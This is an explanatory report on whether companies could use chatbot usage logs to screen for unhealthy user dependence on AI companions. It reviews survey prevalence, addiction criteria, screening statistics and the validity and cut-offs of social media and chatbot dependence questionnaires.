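# Screening usage logs for unhealthy dependence on AI companion chatbots

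## Companion chatbots, behavioural addiction and what a screening test does

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI designed or used for ongoing emotional or social connection. Some apps are designed for this, such as Replika, which gives each user a persistent artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI, where people talk and role-play with fictional characters. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT becomes a companion chatbot when someone uses it the same way.

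All of these products generate usage logs, which automatically record when a person opened the app, how long they stayed and, usually, what they typed. Some users become dependent, meaning that their reliance on the chatbot is hard to control and harms or displaces other parts of their life. It is an open question whether a company could find those users from its logs before anyone reports harm. Answering it takes some knowledge of chatbots, addiction and how screening tests work.

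### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on the wording of the question. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults. About half used chatbots, and 4% used them almost constantly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). One adult in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, 20% used them for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of people aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

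*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", far more than Pew's 4%. The label covers anyone who had used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. One of the seven was amusing themselves, which two thirds of the group had done. Only a fifth had turned to a chatbot when they felt lonely. That is a little over 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure. The two surveys' results therefore probably differ mostly because they define "companion" differently.

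In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Many of the logs relevant to screening are therefore held by companies whose main product is a general assistant, and are mixed with conversations about homework and recipes. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, adds that many people drift from practical to emotional use of such tools within a few days, often without intending to, but gives no figure.

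Surveys of teenagers vary even more. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that figure and found that half of teenagers used them regularly. A few months later, Pew Research Center asked Americans aged 13 to 17 about particular uses and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The gap is more likely due to the different questions than to a fall in use.

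More recent surveys fall between those two. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all the children surveyed. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students and found that nearly three in five had used AI when sad, stressed or lonely, while just over one in ten talked to it for companionship. The students came from schools enrolled in the charity's programmes, so they are not a random national sample. It is clearer that this kind of use is growing than how common it is. A RAND study reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought help from chatbots when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year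 earlier.

These figures give the size of the population a screening programme would have to search, not the number of dependent people in it.

### The six components of behavioural addiction

A behavioural addiction is a pattern of activity, with no drug involved, in which a person loses control and carries on despite harm to their life. The psychologist Mark Griffiths broke the idea into six components, and many designers of questionnaires have since built on them. Researchers at Drexel University looked for all six in 318 Reddit posts. The posters identified themselves as 13 to 17 years old and were writing about their own overreliance on Character.AI. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes what each component looked like:

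- *Salience* means that the activity comes to dominate a person's thoughts and priorities. In the posts, teenagers grew more and more attached to the bots in place of people.
- *Mood modification* is using the activity to change how one feels, as when a teenager opens the chat for relief at each bout of stress or loneliness.
- *Tolerance* is needing more of the activity for the same effect. Some posters used the bots more and more in order to feel satisfied or emotionally steady.
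- *Withdrawal* is feeling bad without it. Posters felt sad, anxious or incomplete when they were away from the bots.
- *Conflict* covers clashes with other people, with work or study, and within oneself. The Drexel team's example is a teenager who wants to keep chatting and feels bad about how much they already do.
- *Relapse* is going back after an attempt to stop, in this case days or weeks after quitting the bot.

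The study shows that teenagers who worry about their chatbot use describe it in terms that fit the addiction model. It cannot show how common such experiences are, because the researchers picked posts that were already about dependency. Finding six components across 318 posts also doesn't mean that any one teenager had all six. The team's reading of salience should be treated with some caution because it relies on emotional attachment, which many people feel towards a chatbot without being harmed.

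Some components would also leave more trace in a log than others. Tolerance might appear as lengthening sessions, and relapse as a deleted account followed by a new one. Withdrawal happens while the person is away from the product, so the log would not record it.

### What the diagnostic manuals recognise

Most psychiatric diagnosis is based on two manuals, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11), and the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM-5, revised as DSM-5-TR). Gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction in the DSM, according to the American Psychiatric Association, and internet gaming appears in an appendix as a condition that needs further study. ICD-11's *Disorders due to addictive behaviours* (2025) lists both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. It also has a residual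 code for "other specified" disorders of this type, but no entry for social media or chatbots.

*Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions* (2025), a review in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, treats problematic social media use as a possible further disorder, alongside compulsive sexual behaviour and compulsive shopping. For chatbots, researchers still dispute whether an addiction exists at all.

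ICD-11's approach to gaming disorder, which is directly relevant to defining dependence on a chatbot, was designed to avoid labelling healthy people who play intensively. According to GCP.Network, a network of clinicians linked to the World Health Organization, it sets a high threshold with three core features: loss of control over gaming, persistence despite negative consequences, and significant impairment in daily life. Experts advise against using tolerance or mood regulation to diagnose gaming disorder, and want more research on withdrawal and preoccupation. This advice rules out two of Griffiths's six components, tolerance and mood modification, and puts two more in doubt, withdrawal and salience (which is close to preoccupation). Conflict and relapse are least affected. A screening programme that counted all six equally would flag many people whom ICD-11's approach deliberately leaves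 out.

### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

Three invented users show why the distinction matters.

Ruth spends four hours a day on Character.AI, writing a long fantasy serial with a cast of characters. She is retired and sleeps well. When her grandchildren visit, she does not open the app for a week and does not much miss it.

Desmond loves his Replika. He says goodnight to it, tells it things he tells nobody else, and would grieve if the company shut it down. He also has a job he likes, spends most weekends with his brother, and chats for about twenty minutes a day.

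Kit talks to a chatbot for forty minutes a night, usually starting after one in the morning. Kit has deleted and reinstalled the app twice, dozes through morning classes, and has stopped answering messages from friends.

Only Kit is dependent in the sense defined above. A company that ranked its users by minutes of use would put Ruth at the top and might never reach Kit, while one that searched conversations for declarations of love would find Desmond. The late-night use and reinstallations in Kit's log are some evidence of dependence, but the unanswered messages are on another app and the missed sleep can only be inferred.

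*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same line for companion chatbots. It holds that attachment, intimacy or affection towards an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's well-being or autonomy. It reserves the term "emotional overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. It also distinguishes overreliance, which is a way of relying on the AI, from the relational harm that may result, and a person can show either without the other.

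Survey answers suggest that users like Desmond are common. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. Yet only 11% would rather talk with AI than with friends or family. Loose definitions can obscure this difference between attachment and dependence. Common Sense Media reports as a sign of "dependency" that 42% of children who use AI daily would find a month without it hard. But the question covered every kind of AI, including homework helpers, and finding a month without something hard may only mean that it is useful, as a car is.

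Distress that predates chatbot use also complicates screening. In the Jed Foundation's research, students who used AI when upset were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026) that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the trouble or students already in distress turn to AI. A signal in usage logs could be ambiguous in the same way, and might detect unhappiness quite well but dependence rather badly.

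### How a screening test differs from a diagnosis

A diagnosis is a judgement about one person, normally made by a clinician who can ask follow-up questions and consider other explanations. Screening is a quick, cheap check on a large group of people, most of whom have no complaint, to decide who needs a closer look. A flag from a screen means only that a user may be dependent. In most of medicine the closer look ends in an established diagnosis, but there is none for chatbot dependence, so anyone who builds a screen must first decide how to judge independently who is dependent, then check the flags against that judgement.

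Suppose a company screens 1,000 users and the yardstick identifies 100 of them as dependent. The numbers below are for illustration only.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not dependent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all users who have the condition, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the test does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. If the test relied on minutes of use, Ruth would probably be among the 90 false alarms and Kit among the 20 missed cases.

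A flagged user, or the employee deciding whether to contact that user, needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Here it is 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half the flags are wrong, even though the test looked good on sensitivity and specificity. This happens because non-cases outnumber cases nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the rarer the condition, the larger the share of wrong flags. Machine-learning papers call positive predictive value precision, and often combine it with sensitivity in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.59 here.

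Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful a screening test is. This test classifies 890 of 1,000 people correctly, but a test that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly.

Most tests give each person a score and flag those who score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so increasing sensitivity usually reduces specificity. Researchers use the *AUC*, or "area under the curve", to judge the scores before anyone has picked a threshold. It is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. The 100 dependent users and 900 others make 90,000 possible pairs of one dependent user and one other user, and an AUC of 0.85 would mean that the dependent user has the higher score in 76,500 of them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0. Because the AUC compares one case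 with one non-case, it does not depend on the base rate, and a test with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare.

### The steps of a screening programme

A company that wanted to build such a programme, or an auditor who wanted to check one, would work through six steps in this order:

1. Choose a yardstick for dependence, whether a questionnaire, an interview or harm that comes to light later.
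2. Choose the signals to take from the log. These may be timing data (when, how often and for how long someone used the product) or the text of the conversations.
3. Separate the user's behaviour from the product's pull, since a notification at midnight can produce a midnight session in somebody who has no problem.
4. Set the threshold for a flag, which means deciding how many false alarms are tolerable for each dependent user found.
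5. Test the flags against later harm, using people whose records played no part in building the test.
6. Act on a flag, having decided beforehand who may look at the person's records and what the company will say or do.

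## What questionnaires for problematic social media use measure

Most researchers who study logs of social media and smartphone use have used a short standard questionnaire as their yardstick, counting anyone who scored above a certain cutoff as a problematic user. Problematic use here means use that a person cannot control well and that harms sleep, work, study or relationships. The term replaces "addiction" where no diagnosis exists, although the questionnaires often have "addiction" in their titles.

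Any fault in a questionnaire affects the accuracy figures for a log signal tested against it, so each questionnaire's rule for classifying people from their answers matters.

### The six questions of the Bergen scale

The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has one question for each of Griffiths's six components. Cecilie Schou Andreassen of the University of Bergen and colleagues first wrote it for Facebook, choosing the strongest question for each component from a pool of 18. They later replaced "Facebook" with "social media". Seven of the nine large studies in the systematic review *Problematic Social Networking Site Use and Comorbid Psychiatric Disorders* used one of these two versions.

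Respondents rate how often six things have happened in the past year, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals run from 6 to 30. The table paraphrases the questions and shows how two invented students answered them.

| Component | How often in the past year the person has… | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | thought a lot about social media or planned to use it | 5 | 2 |
| Tolerance | felt an urge to use it more and more | 4 | 2 |
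| Mood modification | used it to forget personal problems | 4 | 1 |
| Withdrawal | become restless or troubled when prevented from using it | 3 | 3 |
| Relapse | tried to cut down and failed | 2 | 5 |
| Conflict | used it so much that work or studies suffered | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | 19 | 18 |

Suppose Nadia runs a fan account for a band, thinks about it all day and gets good marks, while Owen keeps trying to cut down on social media and is failing two subjects. At a cut-off of 19, which many studies use, Nadia would count as at risk and Owen would not, because the score gives equal weight to salience (how much someone thinks about social media) and conflict (how much using it harms other parts of their life, such as schoolwork).

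Psychologists usually report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to its questions rise and fall together. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and 0.7 is a common minimum. Bányai, Zsila and colleagues (2017), in *Problematic Social Media Use*, found an alpha of 0.85 among 5,961 Hungarian adolescents, while Servidio, Koronczai and colleagues (2022), in *Problematic Smartphone Use and Problematic Social Media Use*, found only 0.69 among 405 Italian students. Scores also seem fairly stable over time. Chen and colleagues, cited in *Social media addiction*, retested young adults after three months and found an intraclass correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These results don't establish what the answers have in common, since six questions about loving football might produce similar figures.

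### Where the cut-offs of 19 and 24 came from

Bányai and colleagues had no diagnosed patients to compare their students with, so they built a comparison group from the students' answers using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar answers. Three groups fitted best, with 78.3% of the students scoring low, 17.2% somewhat higher, and 4.5% high. The team named the last group "at-risk", treated its members as the true cases, and tested which cut-off score identified them best. The final column of the table below is calculated from the team's counts.

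| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Share of students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 38% | 10.8% |
| 18 | 90% | 97% | 54% | 7.1% |
| 19 | 83% | 99% | 73% | 4.7% |
| 21 | 65% | 100% | 90% | 3.0% |
| 23 | 45% | 100% | 96% | 1.9% |

Bányai and colleagues recommended a cutoff of 19. The same six answers produced both the score and the "true cases", so a sensitivity of 83% means only that a simple total recovers most of a group that a more elaborate calculation found in the same data. The at-risk students did report more time on social media (34 hours a week, against 21 in the lowest group), more depressive symptoms and lower self-esteem. This is some outside support, though all of it is self-reported. Bányai and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not replace clinical validation, but thought it better than picking a cutoff ad hoc,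 which seems fair.

A Chinese team, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2021), later recruited 252 adolescents at treatment centres for internet addiction for *Determination the cut-off point for the Bergen social media addiction (BSMAS)*. Each adolescent filled in the Bergen scale, and two psychiatrists who did not know the scores then carried out interviews. There was no official diagnosis to apply, so the team reworded the nine criteria that DSM-5 proposes for internet gaming disorder and required at least five. The psychiatrists diagnosed 28 of the 252.

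A cut-off of 24 identified 27 of the 28 cases and wrongly flagged only 2 of the other 224 respondents. A cut-off of 19 identified all 28 cases but wrongly flagged 36 others, so only 44% of its flags were correct. That percentage would be lower in an ordinary school, where cases are rarer. Luo and colleagues put the prevalence at 3.5% among 21,735 pupils in two cities. At that prevalence, and with the same specificity, fewer than one in five flags from the cut-off of 19 would be correct.

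This is much better evidence than the Hungarian study offers that a high Bergen score reflects a problem a clinician would recognise. But the 224 non-cases also came from centres for internet addiction, and 88% of the sample was male, so the group hardly resembles the users of an app. The interviewers also asked people much the same questions as the questionnaire, including whether they felt restless or irritable when unable to use social media, which may explain part of the near-perfect agreement.

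Luo and colleagues also ran a latent profile analysis on the school pupils, which suggested a cut-off of 23. They took this as support for the statistical method, but their accuracy check counted a Bergen score of 24 or more as the diagnosis, and two thresholds one point apart on the same scale will classify nearly all pupils the same way. The difference between the method's cut-offs in Hungary (19) and China (23) is more informative. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the pupils, and some may come from wording, since the Hungarian answers ran from "never" to "always" and the Chinese ones from "very rarely" to "very often".

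### The Social Media Disorder Scale and the short Smartphone Addiction Scale

The Social Media Disorder Scale is based on the DSM-5 gaming criteria. In *The Social Media Disorder Scale*, van den Eijnden, Lemmens and Valkenburg (2016) reasoned that disordered gaming and disordered social media use are two forms of one internet addiction, so the same nine criteria should define both. They wrote three questions for each criterion and kept the one that fitted best. Six of the nine resemble the Bergen questions, and the other three cover lying about time spent, neglecting hobbies or sport, and problems such as regular arguments. Respondents answer yes or no about the past year.

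The Social Media Disorder Scale counts five yes answers as disorder because DSM-5 requires five criteria for gaming disorder. The cut-off was not based on data from patients. To test the scale, its designers surveyed 2,198 Dutch adolescents online and compared their scores with their answers to a questionnaire on compulsive internet use and to a single question about how addicted to social media they felt. *Validation of the Social Media Disorder Scale using network analysis*, a later study of 13,377 Czech adolescents, puts the cut-off at six.

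The short Smartphone Addiction Scale covers smartphone use as a whole. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *The Smartphone Addiction Scale*, asked seven experts to pick the most relevant questions from a 33-item version, and kept ten. The questions cover problems such as missing planned work, pain in the wrists or neck, using the phone for longer than intended, and hearing from others that one uses it too much. Each answer scores from 1 to 6, so totals run from 10 to 60. Internal consistency (alpha) was 0.91 among 540 pupils at two South Korean schools.

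Here the cut-offs do rest on somebody else's judgement. Clinical psychologists saw a random 90 boys and 60 girls from the sample and judged 15 boys and 16 girls to be addicted, on the basis of tolerance, withdrawal and disturbance of daily life. Kwon and colleagues then chose the score that best matched those judgements:

| | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
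| Boys | 31 | 0.867 | 0.893 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 75 |
| Girls | 33 | 0.875 | 0.886 | 14 of 16 | 5 of 44 |

The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show how few children those rates are based on. One more missed boy would have lowered the sensitivity to 0.8. The team also used the same pupils to choose the cut-offs and to measure their accuracy, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is, and noted that the study was not done in a clinical setting. Even so, an outside judgement of 150 ordinary pupils is a better basis for a cut-off than the one behind the Hungarian cut-off of 19. It is also better in one respect than the basis for the Chinese cut-off of 24, since these children were not already in treatment.

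### How prevalence moves with the scale and the cut-off

In the Hungarian data, raising the Bergen cut-off from 18 to 23 reduces the share of students classed as problematic users from 7.1% to 1.9%. Researchers use different cut-offs. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* uses 18 and notes that no Bergen cut-off has been universally validated. Saffari, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of sleep quality on the association between problematic internet use*, counted only scores above 19. *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* applies two rules that ignore the total score. The liberal rule requires a score of 3 or more on at least four of the six questions, and the conservative rule requires it on all six.

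Nadia counts as a case with a cutoff of 18 or 19 and under the liberal rule, but not with a cutoff of "above 19" or 24 or under the conservative rule. Owen, the one whose life is going wrong, counts as a case only with the cutoff of 18. *The wild west of measurement* (Connolly, Atherton and colleagues, 2021) compared scoring rules of this kind among adolescents.

Different scales widen the range further:

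| Scale and cut-off | Who answered | Share counted as cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen, 19 or more | Hungarian adolescents | 4.7% |
| Bergen, 24 or more | Chinese adolescents | 3.5% |
| Social Media Disorder Scale, six or more | Czech adolescents | 5.1% |
| Short Smartphone Addiction Scale, 31 (male) or 33 (female) | German-speaking Swiss, average age 17 | 16.9% |
| The same | Moroccans, average age 23 | 55.8% |
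| The same, with 33 for other genders | Mental-health patients in London aged 13 to 25 | 48.9% |

The Swiss and Moroccan figures appear in a comparison in *Difficulties in Establishing "Truth" Conditions in the Assessment of Addictive Smartphone Use* (García-Manglano, López-Madrigal and colleagues, 2021). The Moroccan figure would mean that more than half of young Moroccans are addicted to their phones, which is hard to believe. The London figure comes from *Cohort profile* (Bye, Carter and colleagues, 2024). Seven in ten of the London patients had moderate or severe depression, so their high scores may reflect distress as much as phone use.

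García-Manglano and colleagues also showed how much the best cut-off depends on the definition of a true case. They gave the short smartphone scale to young adults in 13 samples from 11 Spanish-speaking countries. They had no clinical interviews, so, like many earlier researchers, they used stand-ins: severe anxiety, severe depression, severe stress, and more than four hours a day on social media. Taking each stand-in alone and in every combination gave 15 definitions of a true case. Across the 13 samples, these definitions produced 195 "best" cut-offs, ranging from 21 to 45.

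The lowest cut-off, based on heavy social media use alone, would count 69% of the Ecuadorian sample as addicted. The highest, based on a definition that required anxiety, depression and heavy use together, would count 7.8% of the Venezuelan sample. Each cut-off was statistically the best for its own definition of a true case. A measure based on anxiety and depression also picks out anxious and depressed people, so a log signal that matched it well might be detecting anxiety and depression.

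### Enthusiasm or illness

Critics object that these scales count enthusiasm as illness. Someone who loves an activity can score on salience and mood modification, but is less likely to score on conflict or relapse.

The Chinese data support the objection about salience. In Luo and colleagues' analysis, 10.2% of pupils scored fairly high on salience and tolerance but much lower on the other four components. These pupils, whom the team called "low-risk high-engagement users", outnumbered the "disordered" group by more than two to one.

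The evidence on mood modification is less clear. Among pupils who scored 24 or more, 41.7% gave the top answer, "very often", to that question, against 0.4% of the rest. This suggests the question is informative, but the comparison is partly circular because a top answer adds five points to the total that defines a case. The article's text and table are also inconsistent about how well mood modification and tolerance matched the diagnosis. The question's usefulness depends on how strong an answer must be to count. In the Czech study, which counted a plain yes, using social media to escape negative feelings was the most common of the nine symptoms, at 26.4% of adolescents, so at that threshold it is not much use for finding the few who are in trouble.

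The way the scales are scored partly answers the objection that they mistake enthusiasm for addiction. An enthusiast who gives the top answer on salience, tolerance and mood modification and the bottom answer on everything else scores 18 on the Bergen scale, one point below the Hungarian cut-off and six below the Chinese one. Boer, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of the Social Media Disorder Scale in Adolescents*, accept that addiction criteria need not indicate harm, and point out that the Social Media Disorder Scale adds questions about problems and displaced activities for that reason. They found that, among 6,626 Dutch adolescents, those with higher scores were more likely to have mental, school and sleep problems.

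These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. Nadia reached 19 with the lowest possible score for conflict. On the Social Media Disorder Scale, a person can answer yes to five questions, those on preoccupation, tolerance, withdrawal, escape and a failed attempt to cut down, without reporting any harm. Questions about harm make a false alarm less likely, but a questionnaire would have to require harm, as ICD-11 does for gaming disorder, to rule out this kind.

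A newer German scale, described in *ICD-11-Based Assessment of Social Media Use Disorder in Adolescents*, is stricter. To meet its criteria, adolescents must pass separate cut-offs on two sub-scores and have had symptoms daily or for longer periods. 3.3% of users met them. But the scale's designers set the cut-offs by comparison with answers to items from the older Social Media Disorder Scale.

### People who call themselves addicted

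Asking people outright whether they are addicted would be simpler. Among the Korean pupils, 24.8% said they were addicted to their smartphones. They averaged 34 on the short scale, above both cut-offs, while those who said they were not addicted averaged 22. The psychologists judged a similar share, 21% of the pupils they saw, to be addicted, though these were not necessarily the same children.

Adults can feel addicted to social media without reporting many symptoms of addiction. In *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly*, Anderson and Wood (2025) surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to it, but only 2% reported enough symptoms to count as at risk. Many of the others may have been calling a strong habit an addiction. The symptom questions also rely on self-report, so the gap doesn't prove that they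 are accurate, but it does make a person's own label a poor measure of addiction. This is a problem for the Social Media Disorder Scale, which was tested partly against how addicted people felt.

Self-report can also understate symptoms. Austermann, Thomasius and Paschke (2021) developed a version for parents partly because adolescents may deny their symptoms, and describe it in *Assessing Problematic Social Media Use in Adolescents by Parental Ratings*.

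### What "validated" means

Researchers routinely call these scales validated, which can refer to several different checks. Most involve only the answers themselves: whether they are consistent with each other, whether a single underlying trait could account for them, and whether people answer the same way a few months later. A scale could pass all of these checks and still measure enthusiasm for social media rather than problematic use.

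Researchers also often check a questionnaire by correlating it with others, and the value of this check depends on which ones they choose. Kwon and colleagues' short scale correlated at 0.96 with the long version, which contains the same ten questions, but at only 0.42 with an internet addiction scale. Researchers at the universities of Bath and Lancaster found that many scales for supposedly distinct technology problems are related to one another. According to Technology Networks' *We Need New Scales To Measure Tech Addiction, Study Suggests*, they concluded that researchers should not use such scales to demonstrate links with mental health.

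A scale can be validated without its cut-off being validated, and a cut-off that works for one group may fail in another, as the cut-off of 19 did at the Chinese treatment centres. None of the four teams that set the main cut-offs used logs to do so, or followed high scorers to see whether they later came to harm. Across the four studies, professionals judged 28 Chinese and 31 Korean adolescents to have the condition, 59 people in all.

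## Whether questionnaires can identify dependence on AI chatbots

Psychologists have quickly written questionnaires about chatbots, mostly by adapting those for social media, smartphones and gaming. Vasiliu (2026) reviews seven of them in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* but gives no cut-off score for any. Vasiliu also says the evidence so far lacks clinical correlates, meaning that researchers have not tied the scores to what clinicians find. A company that wants to use one of these questionnaires therefore has no tested rule for deciding which scores count as dependence.

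### Scales built on addiction criteria

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is based on the DSM-5 criteria for gaming disorder. Respondents rate 11 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so totals run from 11 to 44. The statements cover lingering thoughts of ChatGPT, opening it without meaning to, losing interest in other activities, putting off necessary tasks, losing sleep and hiding the extent of use. They also cover using it to relieve helplessness or anxiety, feeling irritable without it, and failing to cut down. Vasiliu reports that the scale was internally consistent and gave similar results on retest among 1,040 Taiwanese adults. People who used ChatGPT for longer or were more depressed scored higher.

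This scale includes statements on sleep and unfinished tasks, so it should be better than the Bergen scale at finding someone like Kit, who chats past one in the morning and dozes through class. Few ordinary users score high on it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, 2026) gave an adapted version to 114 American adults. Nearly a quarter disagreed with every statement, and only seven averaged above the midpoint.

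In the same survey, using AI for emotional purposes correlated with the score at 0.69, while frequency of use correlated at only 0.44. This seems a good reason to ask why people use a chatbot as well as how often, but part of the difference may arise because the two measures overlap. The measure of emotional purpose asked whether people used AI to manage their feelings, and the scale includes a statement about using it to relieve anxiety. Suh and colleagues also left out the statements on irritability and failed attempts to cut down, because another scale in their survey covered similar topics. Their scores therefore provide little information about relapse, one of the better signs of lost control.

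A shorter scale, the PUCAI-6, has one statement for each of Griffiths's six components, rated from "very rarely" to "very often". *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* (2026) used it with 677 people, after changing "conversational AI" to "generative AI", and found an alpha of 0.85. The PUCAI-6 is very close to the Bergen scale with a different product named, and has the same weakness of giving enthusiasm as much weight as harm.

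The largest test so far, *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers 19,484 Chinese pupils in grades 4 to 9, all of whom had used generative AI. The researchers used a random part of the sample to work out how the answers grouped together and the rest to check the result. Like most checks on the social media scales, this one compares the answers only with each other.

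Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, traced the measures used in 37 studies and found that one study of social chatbots had even taken seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another scale, called Dependence on AI, has five questions whose themes include keeping up one's image and fear of becoming obsolete. These sound more like career worries than dependence on a chatbot, yet five other studies in the review used the scale. Dagnino and colleagues object that most of the scales assume problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming, when researchers should be testing whether it does.

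### Scales for reliance and attachment

The LLM-D12 has 12 statements about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and gives two scores. Six statements measure instrumental dependency, which means relying on the AI to think and decide. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) gives examples such as feeling less confident about decisions without the AI and turning to it for decisions one could make alone with some effort. The other six measure relationship dependency, such as treating the AI as a genuine companion or feeling less alone because of it.

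Two separate scores are useful for a company whose logs include both homework help and conversations about heartbreak. But Desmond, who loves his Replika and has a full life, would probably score high on relationship dependency. The scale's designers accept that dependency, as they define it, need not involve dysfunction. One statement, about the AI reducing the need to talk to other people, does come close to describing harm. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) found the same two groups of statements in Spanish, though some relationship statements were stronger indicators in one language than in another. A company with users in several countries should be wary of applying one relationship cut-off to all of them.

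Goh, a psychologist at Singapore Management University, based the Generative AI Dependency Scale on self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. The scale has three parts, one of which measures preoccupation with the AI. A later study found the same three parts among 411 Turkish respondents, 341 of them women. People with higher scores tended to be lonelier. Goh takes this as a sign that dependency reflects a poor match between people's psychological needs and how they try to meet them. That may be right, but a log signal that correlated with scores on this scale might be detecting loneliness rather than dependence.

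For companion apps in particular, the nearest thing to a dedicated measure is the Chatbot Intensity Scale, which *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used with people on Character.AI. Its seven questions are about:

- the number of chatbots the person feels able to discuss private matters with
- time spent chatting per day
- whether chatting is an everyday activity
- whether it is part of the daily routine
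- pride in using character chatbots
- feeling out of touch after a while without them
- being sorry if they were no longer available

None of these is about loss of control or harm, so Ruth and Desmond could both score high. The questions about daily time and routine also duplicate what a usage log records. If a company tested its log signals against this scale, some of the agreement would come from measuring the same thing twice.

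Other scales combine attachment and loss of control in one score. On one scale that Dagnino and colleagues examined, agreeing that ChatGPT is like an intimate friend or that it is hard to stop using raises the same total, so the total can't distinguish Desmond from Kit.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

These scales do not identify some people who consider themselves dependent on AI. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. They recruited participants in the summer of 2025 through the survey platform Prolific and an internal newsletter for interns. Participants described what AI dependence meant to them and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they felt dependent. The researchers counted as dependent the 74 people,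 about a quarter, who somewhat or strongly agreed.

Everyone also answered statements from existing scales, including the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. On every dependence scale, the average answers of the 74 people fell on the "disagree" side. The team had shortened the scales and applied no cut-off, so saying that the 74 did not score as dependent means only that they disagreed on average. The table gives the median answer in each group and each item's correlation with self-rated dependence.

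| | Called themselves dependent (74) | Others (216) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | Several times a day | Several times a week | 0.53 |
| Change in use over time | Increased a lot | Increased a little | 0.35 |
| Time since first use (1–7) | 4 | 4 | 0.21 |
| Length of a session (1–7) | 2 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Becoming fully absorbed (1–4) | 3 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Relying too much on chatbots (1–4) | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
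| Finding use hard to control (1–4) | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Losing sleep through use (1–4) | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |

Frequency of use correlated with self-rated dependence more closely than any statement from the scales did. Growth in use also distinguished the two groups, but session length did not, which weakens the case for laws that require a warning after a long session. All these figures come from the participants' own estimates, not from logs.

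Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales fail to capture dependence as young people experience it. It seems at least as likely that many of the 74 were not dependent in the sense used here. The typical member of the group disagreed even with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots", and gave the lowest possible answer on loss of control, lost sleep and damaged relationships. The questionnaire had also given an example of harmless dependence, people who depend on glasses to see. Anderson and Wood found a similar gap among Instagram users.

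The written answers partly support this reading. Participants associated dependence with constant use, saving time, and handing over their learning, decisions or emotional work to the AI. If people define dependence as constant use, those who use chatbots constantly will call themselves dependent, and the correlation with frequency of use will partly reflect that definition.

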